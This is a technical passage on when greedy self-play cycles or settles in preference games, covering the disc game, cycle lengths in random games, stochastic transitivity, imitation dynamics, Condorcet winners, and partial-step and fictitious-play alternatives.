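Maimon points out that rock is never a sensible choice in this game. The well matches rock's results against paper and scissors, and does better against rock and the well, so no equilibrium policy plays rock. The equilibrium is to play the other three equally often. Greedy self-play may still return to rock in every loop, because it compares rock and the well only against scissors, where they do equally well. Maimon also proves that when the number of options is even and every win counts the same, no equilibrium policy uses all of them. A loop that visits every option in such a game therefore includes at least one that the equilibrium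 leaves out.

In the five-option game with equal margins, each option has two best responses, so the tie-breaking rule can produce any of the 32 patterns. Breaking ties in favor of the alphabetically first option gives the loop A → B → C → D → A, which has length four. Favoring the alphabetically last option gives E → B → D → E, which has length three. Always taking the nearer winner gives a loop of length five. Programs often break ties by taking the first entry in a list, so reordering the list could change the cycle length even if the preferences stay the same.

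### The disc game

In the disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues, the options are the points of a disc, and the loop of four follows from the payoffs. If two points lie at distances r and s from the centre, and θ is the anticlockwise angle from the first to the second, the first point's payoff is r × s × sin θ. To turn this into a preference probability, let the disc have radius 1 and the margin be 0.4 times the payoff, so that no win rate exceeds 0.9.

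Against a fixed opponent away from the centre, the payoff is highest when r = 1 and sin θ = 1, so the best response is the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from the opponent. A learner that starts on the rim has no tail, and one that starts inside the disc has a tail of one round. The learner then cycles through four points on the rim, which depend on its starting direction. Each point beats one neighbour with probability 0.9, loses to the other with probability 0.9, and ties with the opposite point, as in a ring of four.

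The cycle's length changes if the learner can use only some of the points on the disc. Balduzzi and colleagues place rock, paper and scissors there as three points 120 degrees apart. No two of them are a quarter turn apart, so the learner moves a third of a turn each time and returns to its starting point after three moves.

The same reasoning works for n points spaced evenly around the rim. The point k places ahead has a margin proportional to sin(2πk/n), which is highest when k is the integer nearest to n/4. The learner moves ahead by this k each round, so it is back at its starting point after t rounds if t × k is a multiple of n. This first happens at t = n/gcd(n, k), where gcd is the greatest common divisor.

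| Points n | n/4 | Places moved per round, k | Cycle length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 or 2 | 6 or 3 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 or 3 | 5 or 10 |
| 11 | 2.75 | 3 | 11 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If n is a multiple of 4, some point lies exactly a quarter turn ahead, and the cycle length is four. If n is odd, it is one more or one less than 4k for some whole number k, and the learner moves k places at a time. Because n and 4k differ by 1, n and k have no common factor greater than 1, so the learner visits all n points. If n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, two points tie for closest to a quarter turn ahead. The cycle length is then n or n/2 if the tie-breaking rule always moves the learner the same number of places. A rule that varies from point to point can give other lengths.

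With 1,000 points the cycle has length four, and with 1,001 points it has length 1,001, but the two learners behave almost identically. With 1,001 points, the learner moves 250 places per round, so after four rounds it is one place short of its start, or about a third of a degree. It goes round the disc in slightly more than four rounds, but needs 250 turns round the disc to land on exactly the same point again. In such a game, the number of rounds per turn describes the learner's behaviour better than the cycle length does.

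### Small steps around the disc

A learner that takes small steps goes round the disc more slowly. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction in which a learner improves fastest depends only on the opponent's position and is at right angles to the line from the centre to the opponent. When the learner trains against itself, each step is therefore at right angles to the line from the centre to the learner.

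Suppose the learner is on the rim and takes a step of length η in this direction. The step ends outside the disc, at an angle of arctan(η) from the starting point. Projecting back to the nearest point of the disc reduces the distance from the centre to 1 but leaves the angle unchanged. Each round therefore turns the policy through arctan(η), so a full turn takes about 2π/arctan(η) rounds. With η = 1, the angle is 45 degrees and a full turn takes exactly eight rounds. It takes about 63 rounds with η = 0.1 and about 628 with η = 0.01. As η grows, the angle approaches a quarter turn and the number of rounds approaches four. If 2π/arctan(η) isn't a whole number, the policy passes close to its starting point after one turn but doesn't land on it.

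A learner that starts inside the disc spirals outwards. The improvement direction is weaker closer to the centre, so the length of each step is η times the learner's distance from the centre. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step multiplies that distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, a learner that starts halfway to the rim reaches it after 140 rounds, or a little over two turns. The centre is the only unexploitable point on the disc, so the learner becomes steadily more exploitable as it moves away.

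Once the policy is on the rim with η = 0.1, each version beats the previous one only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for exact best responses. Each version's exploitability is still 0.4, because the point a quarter turn ahead beats it 90 per cent of the time.

### Games made of several discs

The disc game is useful for studying other preference games because every finite preference game is a sum of disc games. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues prove this for finite symmetric zero-sum games, which include any table of margins. Each option has a position in every disc, and its margin over another option is the sum of its payoffs against that option across the discs.

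The five-option game in which every win has a margin of 0.4 needs two discs. In the larger disc, the options sit 72 degrees apart, and each option loses by 0.468 to the next one around the disc and by 0.289 to the one after that. The smaller disc changes these margins by −0.068 and +0.111, so both become 0.4 and the two options that beat it are tied as best responses. With the larger disc alone, the nearer of the two would always be the best response, and the loop would have length five. The tie also allows loops of length three and four.

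A long cycle needs many discs if options that aren't neighbours in the cycle tie. Balduzzi and colleagues find that the payoff table for such a cycle of n agents has rank n − 2 if n is even and n − 1 if n is odd, where the rank is the number of independent rows. Each disc accounts for a rank of two, so a cycle of four fits on one disc, while a cycle of 100 needs 49. Without those ties, one disc can be enough even for a long cycle, since 1,001 points on a single disc have a cycle length of 1,001.

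### Several prompts at once

A language model answers many prompts, and its responses to each may cycle. If the learner chooses its response to each prompt separately, the whole policy repeats only when the responses to all prompts are back at their starting points in the same round. The length of the policy's cycle is therefore the least common multiple of the cycle lengths for the individual prompts.

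Suppose the responses to three prompts have loops of length three, four and five. After 12 rounds, the first two prompts are back at their starting responses, but the third is in the third position of its loop. All three first return together after 60 rounds, by which time the policy has gone through all 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations of responses. Adding a fourth prompt with a loop of length seven would raise the joint length to 420, but one of length three, four or five would leave it at 60. When two lengths share a factor, the policy misses some combinations. For example, loops of length four and six have a joint length of 12, so the policy goes through only 12 of the 24 possible combinations.

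The joint policy starts to loop once its behavior on every prompt is looping, so its tail (the steps before the loop) is as long as the longest tail for any single prompt.

A developer who compares only complete policies could therefore run 50 rounds without finding a repeat, even though none of the three prompts has more than five responses in use. Comparing the responses to one prompt at a time would reveal the shorter loops much sooner. The calculation assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. In a neural network the prompts share parameters, so an update that improves the response to one prompt can change the response to another, and the length of the joint cycle may not be the least common multiple.

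### Cycle lengths in random games

The examples so far show which cycle lengths are possible. To find out which are typical, researchers study games with many options and randomly drawn payoffs.

When two players with n options each take turns best-responding, Karelas and colleagues find that the expected number of loops grows like ½ log n (natural logarithm) in several classes of game. This is about 3.5 for n = 1,000 and about 7 for n = 1,000,000, although the formula gives only the leading part of the growth. The longest loop has a length of order √n. For any chosen probability below 1, there are two fixed multiples of √n such that the length lies between them with at least that probability when n is large.

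The square root comes from the same counting as the birthday problem. In a random game, the best response to a new option is close to a random choice from all n options. After t different options, the next one repeats an earlier one with a probability of about t/n. These probabilities add up to roughly t²/(2n) over the first t rounds, so a repeat becomes likely once t is comparable to √n. With 10,000 options, this takes a few hundred rounds at most, far fewer than the 10,000 possible in a ring.

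Karelas and colleagues count each player's moves separately, so their cycle lengths need converting for a single policy. In noisy rock-paper-scissors, two players taking turns make six moves before both return to their starting options, while a single policy has a cycle length of three. Two players can follow a single-policy cycle of even length in two separate ways, depending on which of them plays which half of the options, so it appears twice in the paper's count, while a cycle of odd length appears once. The expected number of cycles in their symmetric games, where both players have the same payoff table, therefore grows like ¾ log n instead of the ½ log n that results from counting each cycle once, as in greedy self-play.

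*Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, by Heinrich and colleagues, examines which loop a learner reaches, rather than how many exist, when two players have m actions each and unrelated payoffs. For large m, the probability that they reach a pure equilibrium is about √(π/m), which is 18 per cent for m = 100 and 5.6 per cent for m = 1,000. Around 63 per cent of such games have a pure equilibrium, so the players usually don't reach one even when it exists.

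Heinrich and colleagues also find that the players are about equally likely to end in a loop of any short length, and very unlikely to end in one much longer than √m. This fits with the results of Karelas and colleagues, who show that a game has on average 1/ℓ loops in which each player uses ℓ actions. Longer loops are therefore rarer, but the players can enter them at more points, and the two effects cancel out. The players also start repeating quickly. The probability that they make x√(2m) moves without a repeat is about e^(−x²/2), so with 1,000 actions each, half of all games have a repeat within about 53 moves.

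None of these theorems directly covers a preference game. A preference game has a single, skew-symmetric table of margins, so y's margin over x is always minus x's margin over y. Karelas and colleagues start with a table of independent entries and derive the second player's payoffs from it. In their zero-sum games, one player's gain is the other's loss, but the players' options are unrelated. In their symmetric games, both players have the same options, but the payoff of y against x is independent of the payoff of x against y. Heinrich and colleagues draw the two players' payoffs independently.

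The difference affects the shortest loops most, since a preference game without ties has no loops of length two, and a large set of random options rarely includes an unbeaten one where greedy self-play could stop. Although the two papers don't prove it, the √n scale may well still hold for longer loops, because the margins that determine the best responses to two different options share only one comparison.

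Real preferences are also far from random draws. Most people prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, so many margins favor the correct answer, and two nearly identical responses tend to win and lose against the same opponents. A set of 10,000 responses may therefore behave like a much smaller set, with a loop confined to a few responses of similar quality. Even a small departure from independence can change the outcome. Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for two players whose payoffs are equal with a fixed probability p and independent otherwise. For any p above zero, the probability that the players reach a pure equilibrium approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

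## When greedy self-play settles

Greedy self-play settles if it reaches an option that no other option beats and the tie-breaking rule then keeps it there. If a single scale of strength underlies the preferences, the learner reaches the best option in one round. If the n options merely have a consistent ranking, it may need n − 1 rounds. A Condorcet winner alone doesn't guarantee that the learner will settle, because the learner may cycle among weaker options and never pick it.

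### When one round is enough

The Bradley-Terry model turns strengths into win rates. It gives each option y a score s(y) and sets

P(y ≻ z) = 1/(1 + e^(s(z) − s(y))).

Reward models for language models usually assume that the odds that y beats z are e^(s(y) − s(z)), where s is the score given to each response. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If T beats M at odds of 2 to 1 and M beats L at odds of 2 to 1, then T beats L at odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains that this multiplication rule, which Good proposed in 1955, is enough to derive the Bradley-Terry model.

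The same rule also means that, under Bradley-Terry, if a rater compares each pair of three options once, the results are equally likely to form a cycle in either direction. For T, M and L, each direction has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or 8.9 per cent, so about 18 per cent of trials produce a cycle even though the underlying preferences are transitive. A cycle among single comparisons is therefore little evidence that greedy self-play would cycle. In noisy rock-paper-scissors, the two directions have very different probabilities, 72.9 and 0.1 per cent.

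Under Bradley-Terry, P(y ≻ z) rises with s(y) for every z, so the option with the highest score is the best response to every opponent. This includes mixed opponents, because the win rate against a mixture is a weighted average of the win rates against its options. Greedy self-play therefore picks the top option in its first round and keeps choosing it. The same holds for any formula in which the win rate rises with the difference in scores, a family that *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) calls linear stochastic transitivity.

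Strong stochastic transitivity gives the same result without scores. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) defines it as the existence of a ranking in which a higher option does at least as well as a lower one against every third option. The top option has the highest win rate against every option, so one round is again enough. Suppose T beats M with probability 0.7, M beats L with probability 0.8 and T beats L with probability 0.85. Bradley-Terry scores that fit the first two probabilities would give about 0.90 for the third, so no scores fit all three exactly, but T is still the best response to all three options.

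Many papers use a different definition, which requires P(x ≻ z) to be at least as high as both P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ z) whenever x at least ties with y and y at least ties with z. *To stay discovered* (2018) proves that the two definitions are equivalent. To derive the ranking from the second definition, suppose x at least ties with y, and let z be any third option.

- If y at least ties with z, the definition directly gives P(x ≻ z) ≥ P(y ≻ z).
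- If z beats y but not x, then P(x ≻ z) is at least 1/2 and P(y ≻ z) is below it.
- If z beats both, the definition applied to z, x and y gives P(z ≻ y) ≥ P(z ≻ x), which again means P(x ≻ z) ≥ P(y ≻ z).

Ties for the best response can slow the learner down. If the higher-ranked option in every pair wins with probability 0.8, all the options above L are equally good responses to L. A tie-breaking rule that picks the lowest of them moves the learner up one place at a time. The learner still can't move down, because each best response beats the current option until the learner reaches the top.

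### When the learner has to climb

Two weaker conditions also apply to options x, y and z when x at least ties with y and y at least ties with z. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(x ≻ z) to be at least the smaller of P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ z). Weak stochastic transitivity only requires P(x ≻ z) to be at least 1/2. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), the weak condition is equivalent to transitivity of the underlying preference relation.

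*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) orders these models by implication. Bradley-Terry implies the strong condition, which implies the moderate condition, which implies the weak one. Each row of the table below satisfies the named condition but none of the stronger ones.

| Condition | T over M | M over L | T over L | Path from L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
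| Bradley-Terry | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | L → T |
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | L → T |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | L → M → T |
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | L → M → T |

In the last row, M is the best response to L because M beats L 90 per cent of the time and T beats L only 60 per cent. T is then the best response to M, and nothing beats T.

If preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and there are no ties, the n options have a strict ranking in which each beats all those below it. The best response to any option except the top one beats that option, so each round moves the learner up at least one place, and it gets from the bottom to the top in at most n − 1 rounds. The same limit holds for a mixed starting policy. The bottom option loses to every other, so it can't be the best response to anything, and the first round produces an option at least one place above it.

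The moderate condition doesn't improve the limit. Suppose there are four options, and each beats everything ranked below it with a fixed probability: 0.7 for the top option, 0.8 for the second and 0.9 for the third. The best response to the bottom option is the third, the best response to the third is the second, and the best response to the second is the top. The pattern extends to any number of options if the win rates fall towards 1/2 as the ranking rises.

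Ties don't cause a cycle under the weak condition. Any option that ties with an unbeaten one is also unbeaten, so the learner can only move among equally good options. The earlier game in which A beats C, C beats B, and A and B tie violates the condition. B ties with A and A beats C, so the condition requires B to at least tie with C, but B loses to C.

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* notes that under only the moderate or weak condition, no method can consistently estimate the preference probabilities in the worst case. This makes an exact best response hard to find, but the learner doesn't need one here. Any option that truly beats the current one ranks higher, so the learner still improves if it picks one that isn't the best response.

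### Copying winners

In economics, *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies a similar process. An imitator plays a symmetric game repeatedly and copies the opponent's last action only if the opponent did strictly better in that round. The idea came from an experiment in which people chose production quantities against computer programs. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that imitated the more successful player.

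To find out how badly an imitator can do, Duersch and colleagues assume an opponent who knows the imitator's rule and starting action, plans ahead without limit and never makes a mistake. They prove that her total lead can grow without bound exactly when some subset of the actions resembles rock-paper-scissors, meaning that each action in the subset loses to another in it. They call the payoff table of such a subset a generalised rock-paper-scissors matrix.

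If such a subset exists and the imitator starts in it, the opponent can always play a member that beats the imitator's current action. The imitator copies it, and the opponent wins again the next round with another member. Conversely, an opponent can win infinitely many rounds of a finite game only by repeating a sequence of actions. The paper shows that she can drop any rounds she doesn't win, so each remaining action in the sequence beats the one before. These actions form such a subset.

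Duersch and colleagues call this sequence an imitation cycle. If the imitator plays yₜ and the opponent beats it with xₜ, the imitator plays xₜ in the next round. The imitator's actions therefore form a chain in which each action beats the one before it. Greedy self-play produces the same kind of chain if it keeps its current option in a tie. The current policy takes the imitator's role, and the best response takes the opponent's. In the theorem, the opponent may choose any winning action, but greedy self-play always chooses the one with the largest margin.

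If no subset of options resembles rock-paper-scissors, a procedure that keeps moving to an option that beats the current one can never return to an earlier option. Any such procedure, including greedy self-play once it reaches a pure policy, therefore settles within n − 1 rounds. If a subset does resemble rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can lead an imitator around it forever, but greedy self-play may still escape because the best response may lie outside the subset.

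When no two options tie, having no such subset is equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity. With ties, it is a weaker condition. In the game just described, C beats B and A beats C, but B only ties with A, so the chain of winners ends at A. Duersch and colleagues warn that their results depend on the imitator keeping its current action after a tie. In their example, two firms sell the same product and compete on price. When the imitator charges what the product costs to make, a rival who charges more ties with it, since neither makes a profit. If the imitator then copies the higher price, the rival can undercut it step by step until the price is back at cost, then start again.

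*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) considers the game as a whole. A pure saddle point is a pair of pure strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. The paper proves that a finite symmetric zero-sum game has one exactly when at least one option is unbeaten, meaning that its full payoff table is not a generalised rock-paper-scissors matrix. The proof uses the fact that if such a game has any pure saddle point, it also has one where both players choose the same option. That option is a best response to itself, so nothing beats it.

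The two theorems have different conditions. An unbeaten option gives the game a pure saddle point even if other options form a cycle, but imitation is safe from every starting action only if no options form a cycle.

### Conditions that rule out every cycle

Checking every subset can be a lot of work, so Duersch and colleagues also give simpler conditions that rule out a cycle. One is quasiconcavity, which holds when the options can be put in a single order so that the win rate against each opponent rises to one peak and then falls.

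Suppose, for example, that raters' ideal response lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 600 words, and each rater prefers the response closer to their ideal. The table shows the percentage of raters who prefer the row length to the column length.

| Words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 50 |
| 200 | 75 | 50 | 41.7 | 50 | 58.3 |
| 300 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 50 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
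| 400 | 58.3 | 50 | 41.7 | 50 | 75 |
| 500 | 50 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 25 | 50 |

Every column has one peak. Starting at 100 words, greedy self-play moves to 200 and then to 300, where it stays. Against the 100-word response, the 200-word response does better than the 300-word one, because raters whose ideals lie between 150 and 200 words also prefer it. The strong condition therefore fails, even though greedy self-play settles.

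A learner on such a line may overshoot the unbeaten options. Duersch and colleagues show that each new winner lies strictly inside the range that earlier winners left open. This range shrinks until the learner reaches an unbeaten option.

A stronger condition is additive separability, where each margin is the difference of two ratings. The imitator's total loss then never exceeds the largest possible loss in a single round. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) proves that additively separable games are exactly those in which this bound holds even for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action whether or not it won. In these games, the margins around any cycle of three options add up to zero, as the log-odds do under Bradley-Terry.

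Copying losing moves can hurt a player even when the options have a clear ranking. The 2013 paper includes a game in which C beats A by 1 point, A beats B by 1 point, and C beats B by 10 points. An imitator that copies only winners never leaves C once it reaches it. Tit-for-tat also copies losing moves, so an opponent who plays A, B and C in rotation against it loses 1 point twice and then gains 10, a net gain of 8 points per cycle.

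### A Condorcet winner can stay out of reach

Suppose we add a fourth option, W, to noisy rock-paper-scissors. W beats each of the others with probability 0.6, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only equilibrium policy.

| | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Against W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Paper | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Scissors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
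| W | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Best response | Paper | Scissors | Rock | W |

Starting from Rock, greedy self-play repeats the same loop and never reaches W. W beats all three options in the loop, but in every round another option beats the current policy by more. Each policy in the loop has an exploitability of 0.4, even though W, which has an exploitability of zero, is always available. Duersch and colleagues use a game of this type, rock-paper-scissors with one extra action, to show that a game can have a pure saddle point without being quasiconcave under any ordering of its actions.

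Greedy self-play can reach W from a mixed starting policy. If that policy plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, W is the best response whenever r − s, s − p and p − r are all below 0.25. The equal mixture therefore leads straight to W, but the mixture 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 leads to Paper and into the loop. The same condition applies if the starting policy also plays W. For example, if the starting policy plays W 70 per cent of the time and Rock 30 per cent, Paper wins 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 55 per cent of the time against it, and W wins only 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 53 per cent. Training then moves to Paper, enters the loop and never returns to W.

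When W beats all three options equally often, greedy self-play chooses it if its margin is above 0.4, the margin of each step in the loop. At exactly 0.4, the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. A margin above 0.4 over just one member of the loop is also enough. For example, if W beats Rock 91 per cent of the time and Paper and Scissors only 51 per cent, a learner that starts at Paper moves to Scissors, then Rock, then W.

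### Choosing any winner at random

A learner that chooses at random among all the options that beat the current one does reach W. Paper and W both beat Rock, so from Rock the learner moves to W half the time. The chance is the same from Paper and from Scissors. Reaching W takes two rounds on average, and the chance of not reaching it within ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. The learner then stays at W, because nothing beats it.

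The argument works in any preference game with a Condorcet winner. At most n − 1 options beat the current one, and the Condorcet winner is always among them, so the learner has at least a 1/(n − 1) chance of reaching it each round. The learner therefore reaches it with probability 1, in at most n − 1 rounds on average.

When the options have a strict ranking, moving to a random option that beats the current one can also be faster than greedy self-play. Reaching the top from the bottom of n options takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1) rounds on average, since each round moves to a random higher place. For 1,000 options, this is about 7.5 rounds. Greedy self-play can take 999 rounds if each option loses most heavily to the one just above it.

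The method needs a Condorcet winner that strictly beats the others. If W only tied with Rock, Paper and Scissors, it would still be unbeaten, but the learner would never choose it. Requiring a minimum margin causes a similar problem. In the original example, the looser self-play algorithm of Balduzzi and colleagues could not move to W if its required margin were above 0.1. But if the required margin is low, a developer needs many comparisons to tell a win rate slightly above one half from one slightly below it.

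### Random errors help much less

Suppose the learner uses greedy self-play but in one round out of 100 picks one of the four options uniformly at random. From the loop, a random pick moves it to W after 400 rounds on average. Three of the four options are in the loop, so from W a random pick moves it back after only 133 rounds on average. In the long run, it spends only a quarter of its time at W.

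The error rate doesn't change this share. Let w be the long-run probability of being at W and ε the error rate. The learner is at W if it was there before and made no error, or if it just made an error that landed on W, so w = (1 − ε)w + ε/4. This gives w = 1/4 for any ε above zero. More frequent errors only make the learner switch between W and the loop more often.

If W instead had a margin above 0.4, it would be the best response to everything, and the learner would return to it in the next error-free round. With the same error rate, the learner would be at W 99.25 per cent of the time.

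Rejecting any random pick that loses to the current policy would also solve the problem in the original example. The learner could still move from the loop to W but couldn't move back. An imitator gains the same protection by copying only winners.

### Better responses in random games

Games with random payoffs show a similar contrast. In the large two-player games that Heinrich and colleagues study, best responses rarely lead to a pure equilibrium even when one exists. Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, prove that if each player instead moves to a randomly chosen improvement, the players in large games almost always find a pure equilibrium when there is one.

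The difference arises because best-response play gets trapped more easily. It is stuck as soon as an action comes up again, while random improvement is trapped only in a set of positions that no improving move leaves. Large random games that have a pure equilibrium almost never also have such a set.

Best-response play does better in some other random games. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024) show in *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* that when there are many players with two actions each, play reaches a pure equilibrium before any trap with high probability. A player who can improve has only one other action to switch to, so the best response and the better response are the same. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) prove the result mentioned earlier in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, for two players whose payoffs sometimes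 coincide. Neither result applies to a preference game, which has two players with opposed interests.

### How often a Condorcet winner exists

Suppose a fair coin decides which option wins in each pair of n options. A given option beats all n − 1 others with probability 1/2^(n−1). At most one option can do this, so the probability that some option does is the sum over all n options, n/2^(n−1). *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (Saile and Suksompong, 2018) adds the probabilities in the same way for a model in which the options are ranked and the lower-ranked one wins each pair with some fixed probability p. For p below 1/2, the sum is ((1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ)/(1 − 2p).

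The table shows both results, with p = 0.1 in the second case. The last column gives the lowest possible probability when three raters independently draw their rankings from any one population and the majority decides each pair. It uses a formula from *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) that simplifies to (3n − 2)/n² for three raters.

| Options n | Fair coin | Ranking with 10% upsets | Three raters, lowest possible |
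|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 91% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 73.8% | 52% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 43.6% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.0038% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

If a coin flip decides the preference between each pair of 20 options, only about one game in 26,000 has a Condorcet winner. Greedy self-play would often miss the winner even in those games. If the margins are also random, the Condorcet winner is the best response in a given round with probability about 2/n, where n is the number of options. The learner usually starts repeating after on the order of √n rounds, so its chance of reaching the winner is roughly of order 1/√n.

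Coin flips are an unrealistic model of preferences because they make each comparison independent of the others. When raters rank the options, an option that several of them place near the top beats many others. Sauermann proves that if three raters rank n options uniformly at random, the probability of a Condorcet winner is about 2.78/√n for large n, or roughly 28 per cent for 100 options and 2.8 per cent for 10,000.

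The probability can be lower than it is for random rankings. Sauermann shows that it is lowest when every rater uses the same circular list of options and starts at a random point on it. With three options, this gives the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox. She points out that the probability should be higher in real populations, because some options are better in ways that most people recognise.

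Even a clear overall ranking may not produce a Condorcet winner if there are many options. Saile and Suksompong show that if each lower-ranked option beats a higher-ranked one with probability c/n, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches e^(−c) as n grows. With 100 options and a 1 per cent chance of an upset in each pair, it is about 37 per cent. They also note that upset rates vary in practice, as with "bogey teams", weak teams that often beat certain stronger ones. Such a team can draw greedy self-play away from a Condorcet winner, because it may be the best response to a strong opponent even though it loses to most others.

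## Smaller steps and averaging over past opponents

Greedy self-play replaces the whole policy in every round and forgets all earlier ones. Three common alternatives each change this in a different way:

- Partial steps mix a fraction α of the best response into the current policy and keep the rest of it.
- Fictitious play finds a best response to the average of all past policies.
- Multiplicative weights raises or lowers the probability of each option according to its win rate against the current policy.

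In noisy rock-paper-scissors, a policy updated in partial steps ends up in a small loop around the equilibrium. Under fictitious play, the average of the policies converges while the latest policy keeps changing. Under multiplicative weights, the latest policy moves away from the equilibrium, though the average can still approach it.

### Partial steps

Suppose the learner starts at Rock and mixes in 10 per cent of the best response each round, so α = 0.1. It adds Paper for 11 rounds, until Scissors becomes the best response, then Scissors for seven rounds and Rock for five. The table shows the policy each time the best response changes.

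| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability | Option added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | Paper |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.686 | 0 | 0.149 | Scissors |
| 18 | 0.150 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.077 | Rock |
| 23 | 0.498 | 0.194 | 0.308 | 0.076 | Paper |
| 27 | 0.327 | 0.471 | 0.202 | 0.058 | Scissors |
| 31 | 0.214 | 0.309 | 0.477 | 0.067 | Rock |
| 35 | 0.485 | 0.203 | 0.313 | 0.069 | Paper |

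From round 24, the learner adds each option four times in a row, and the policy approaches a 12-round loop. Exploitability there stays between 0.048 and 0.066, far below the 0.4 of greedy self-play. Each version beats the one before it less than 51 per cent of the time.

The loop comes from the size of the steps. If the learner moves continuously, it reaches the equilibrium in the limit. Let M(b, π) be the margin of the best response b over the current policy π, and let the policy move as dπ/dt = b − π. The exploitability V equals M(b, π). Since a margin is an average over the opponent's options, as long as b remains the best response,

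dV/dt = M(b, b) − M(b, π) = 0 − V = −V.

When the best response switches from one option to another, the two are tied, so V doesn't jump. V therefore falls as e^(−t) in any preference game. Starting from Rock, it is 0.4e^(−t), or about 0.003 at t = 5. *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) credits this way of computing the derivative to Christopher Harris, who published it in 1998. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) uses a similar argument for games that move between several states.

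*Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* describes a permanent triangular cycle in some versions of rock-paper-scissors. This cycle can't occur in a preference game, because it requires payoffs that don't sum to a constant, and the players' payoffs in a preference game always sum to a constant.

With a constant α, exploitability still shrinks to 1 − α times its previous value in each round that leaves the best response unchanged. But a step can overshoot the point where two options tie, which gives the new best response a small lead, and these leads keep the cycle going.

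The size of a loop depends on m, the number of times in a row the learner adds each option. Let q = (1 − α)^m. Just after a run of Rock, the policy plays Rock, Scissors and Paper in the proportions 1 : q : q², so its exploitability is 0.4(1 − q)/(1 + q + q²). The run lasts m rounds only if Paper doesn't overtake Rock as the best response earlier, which requires (1 − q)² to be at most α(1 + q + q²). For small α, this allows any m up to about √(3/α). The peak exploitability is then about 0.13α in the smallest loop and 0.23√α in the largest.

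| α | Possible run lengths m | Peak exploitability, smallest loop | Peak exploitability, largest loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 5 | 0.015 | 0.084 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 17 | 0.0013 | 0.025 |

The square root is only a rough guide to where a learner ends up, because the calculation covers just loops with equal runs. Two papers prove more general results. Hofbauer and Bednarik (2017), in *Discretized best-response dynamics for the rock-paper-scissors game*, show that with any fixed step, the equilibrium repels nearby policies and a ring around it attracts them. *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2019) proves that every starting policy approaches one of finitely many periodic loops.

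### Fictitious play

In work published in 1951, George Brown proposed fictitious play as a way to calculate equilibria. In each round, the learner finds the best response to the average of all past policies and then includes it in that average. After t rounds, adding a new best response moves the average a fraction α = 1/(t + 1) of the way toward it, so the steps shrink as policies accumulate.

Wang (2025) shows in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that if the learner in rock-paper-scissors breaks ties in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors, it plays Rock once, Paper three times, Scissors five times, Rock seven times and so on.

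| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average | Next option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Paper |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | Scissors |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.089 | Rock |
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.075 | Paper |
| 25 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 0.064 | Scissors |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 33 | 0.028 | Paper |
| 10,000 | 3,400 | 3,267 | 3,333 | 0.0027 | Paper |

After n runs, t = n² rounds have passed, and the counts that determine the best response differ by about 2n/3. The exploitability of the average is therefore about 0.4 × (2n/3)/n², or 0.27/√t. This agrees with the rough square-root rule for partial steps with α = 1/t.

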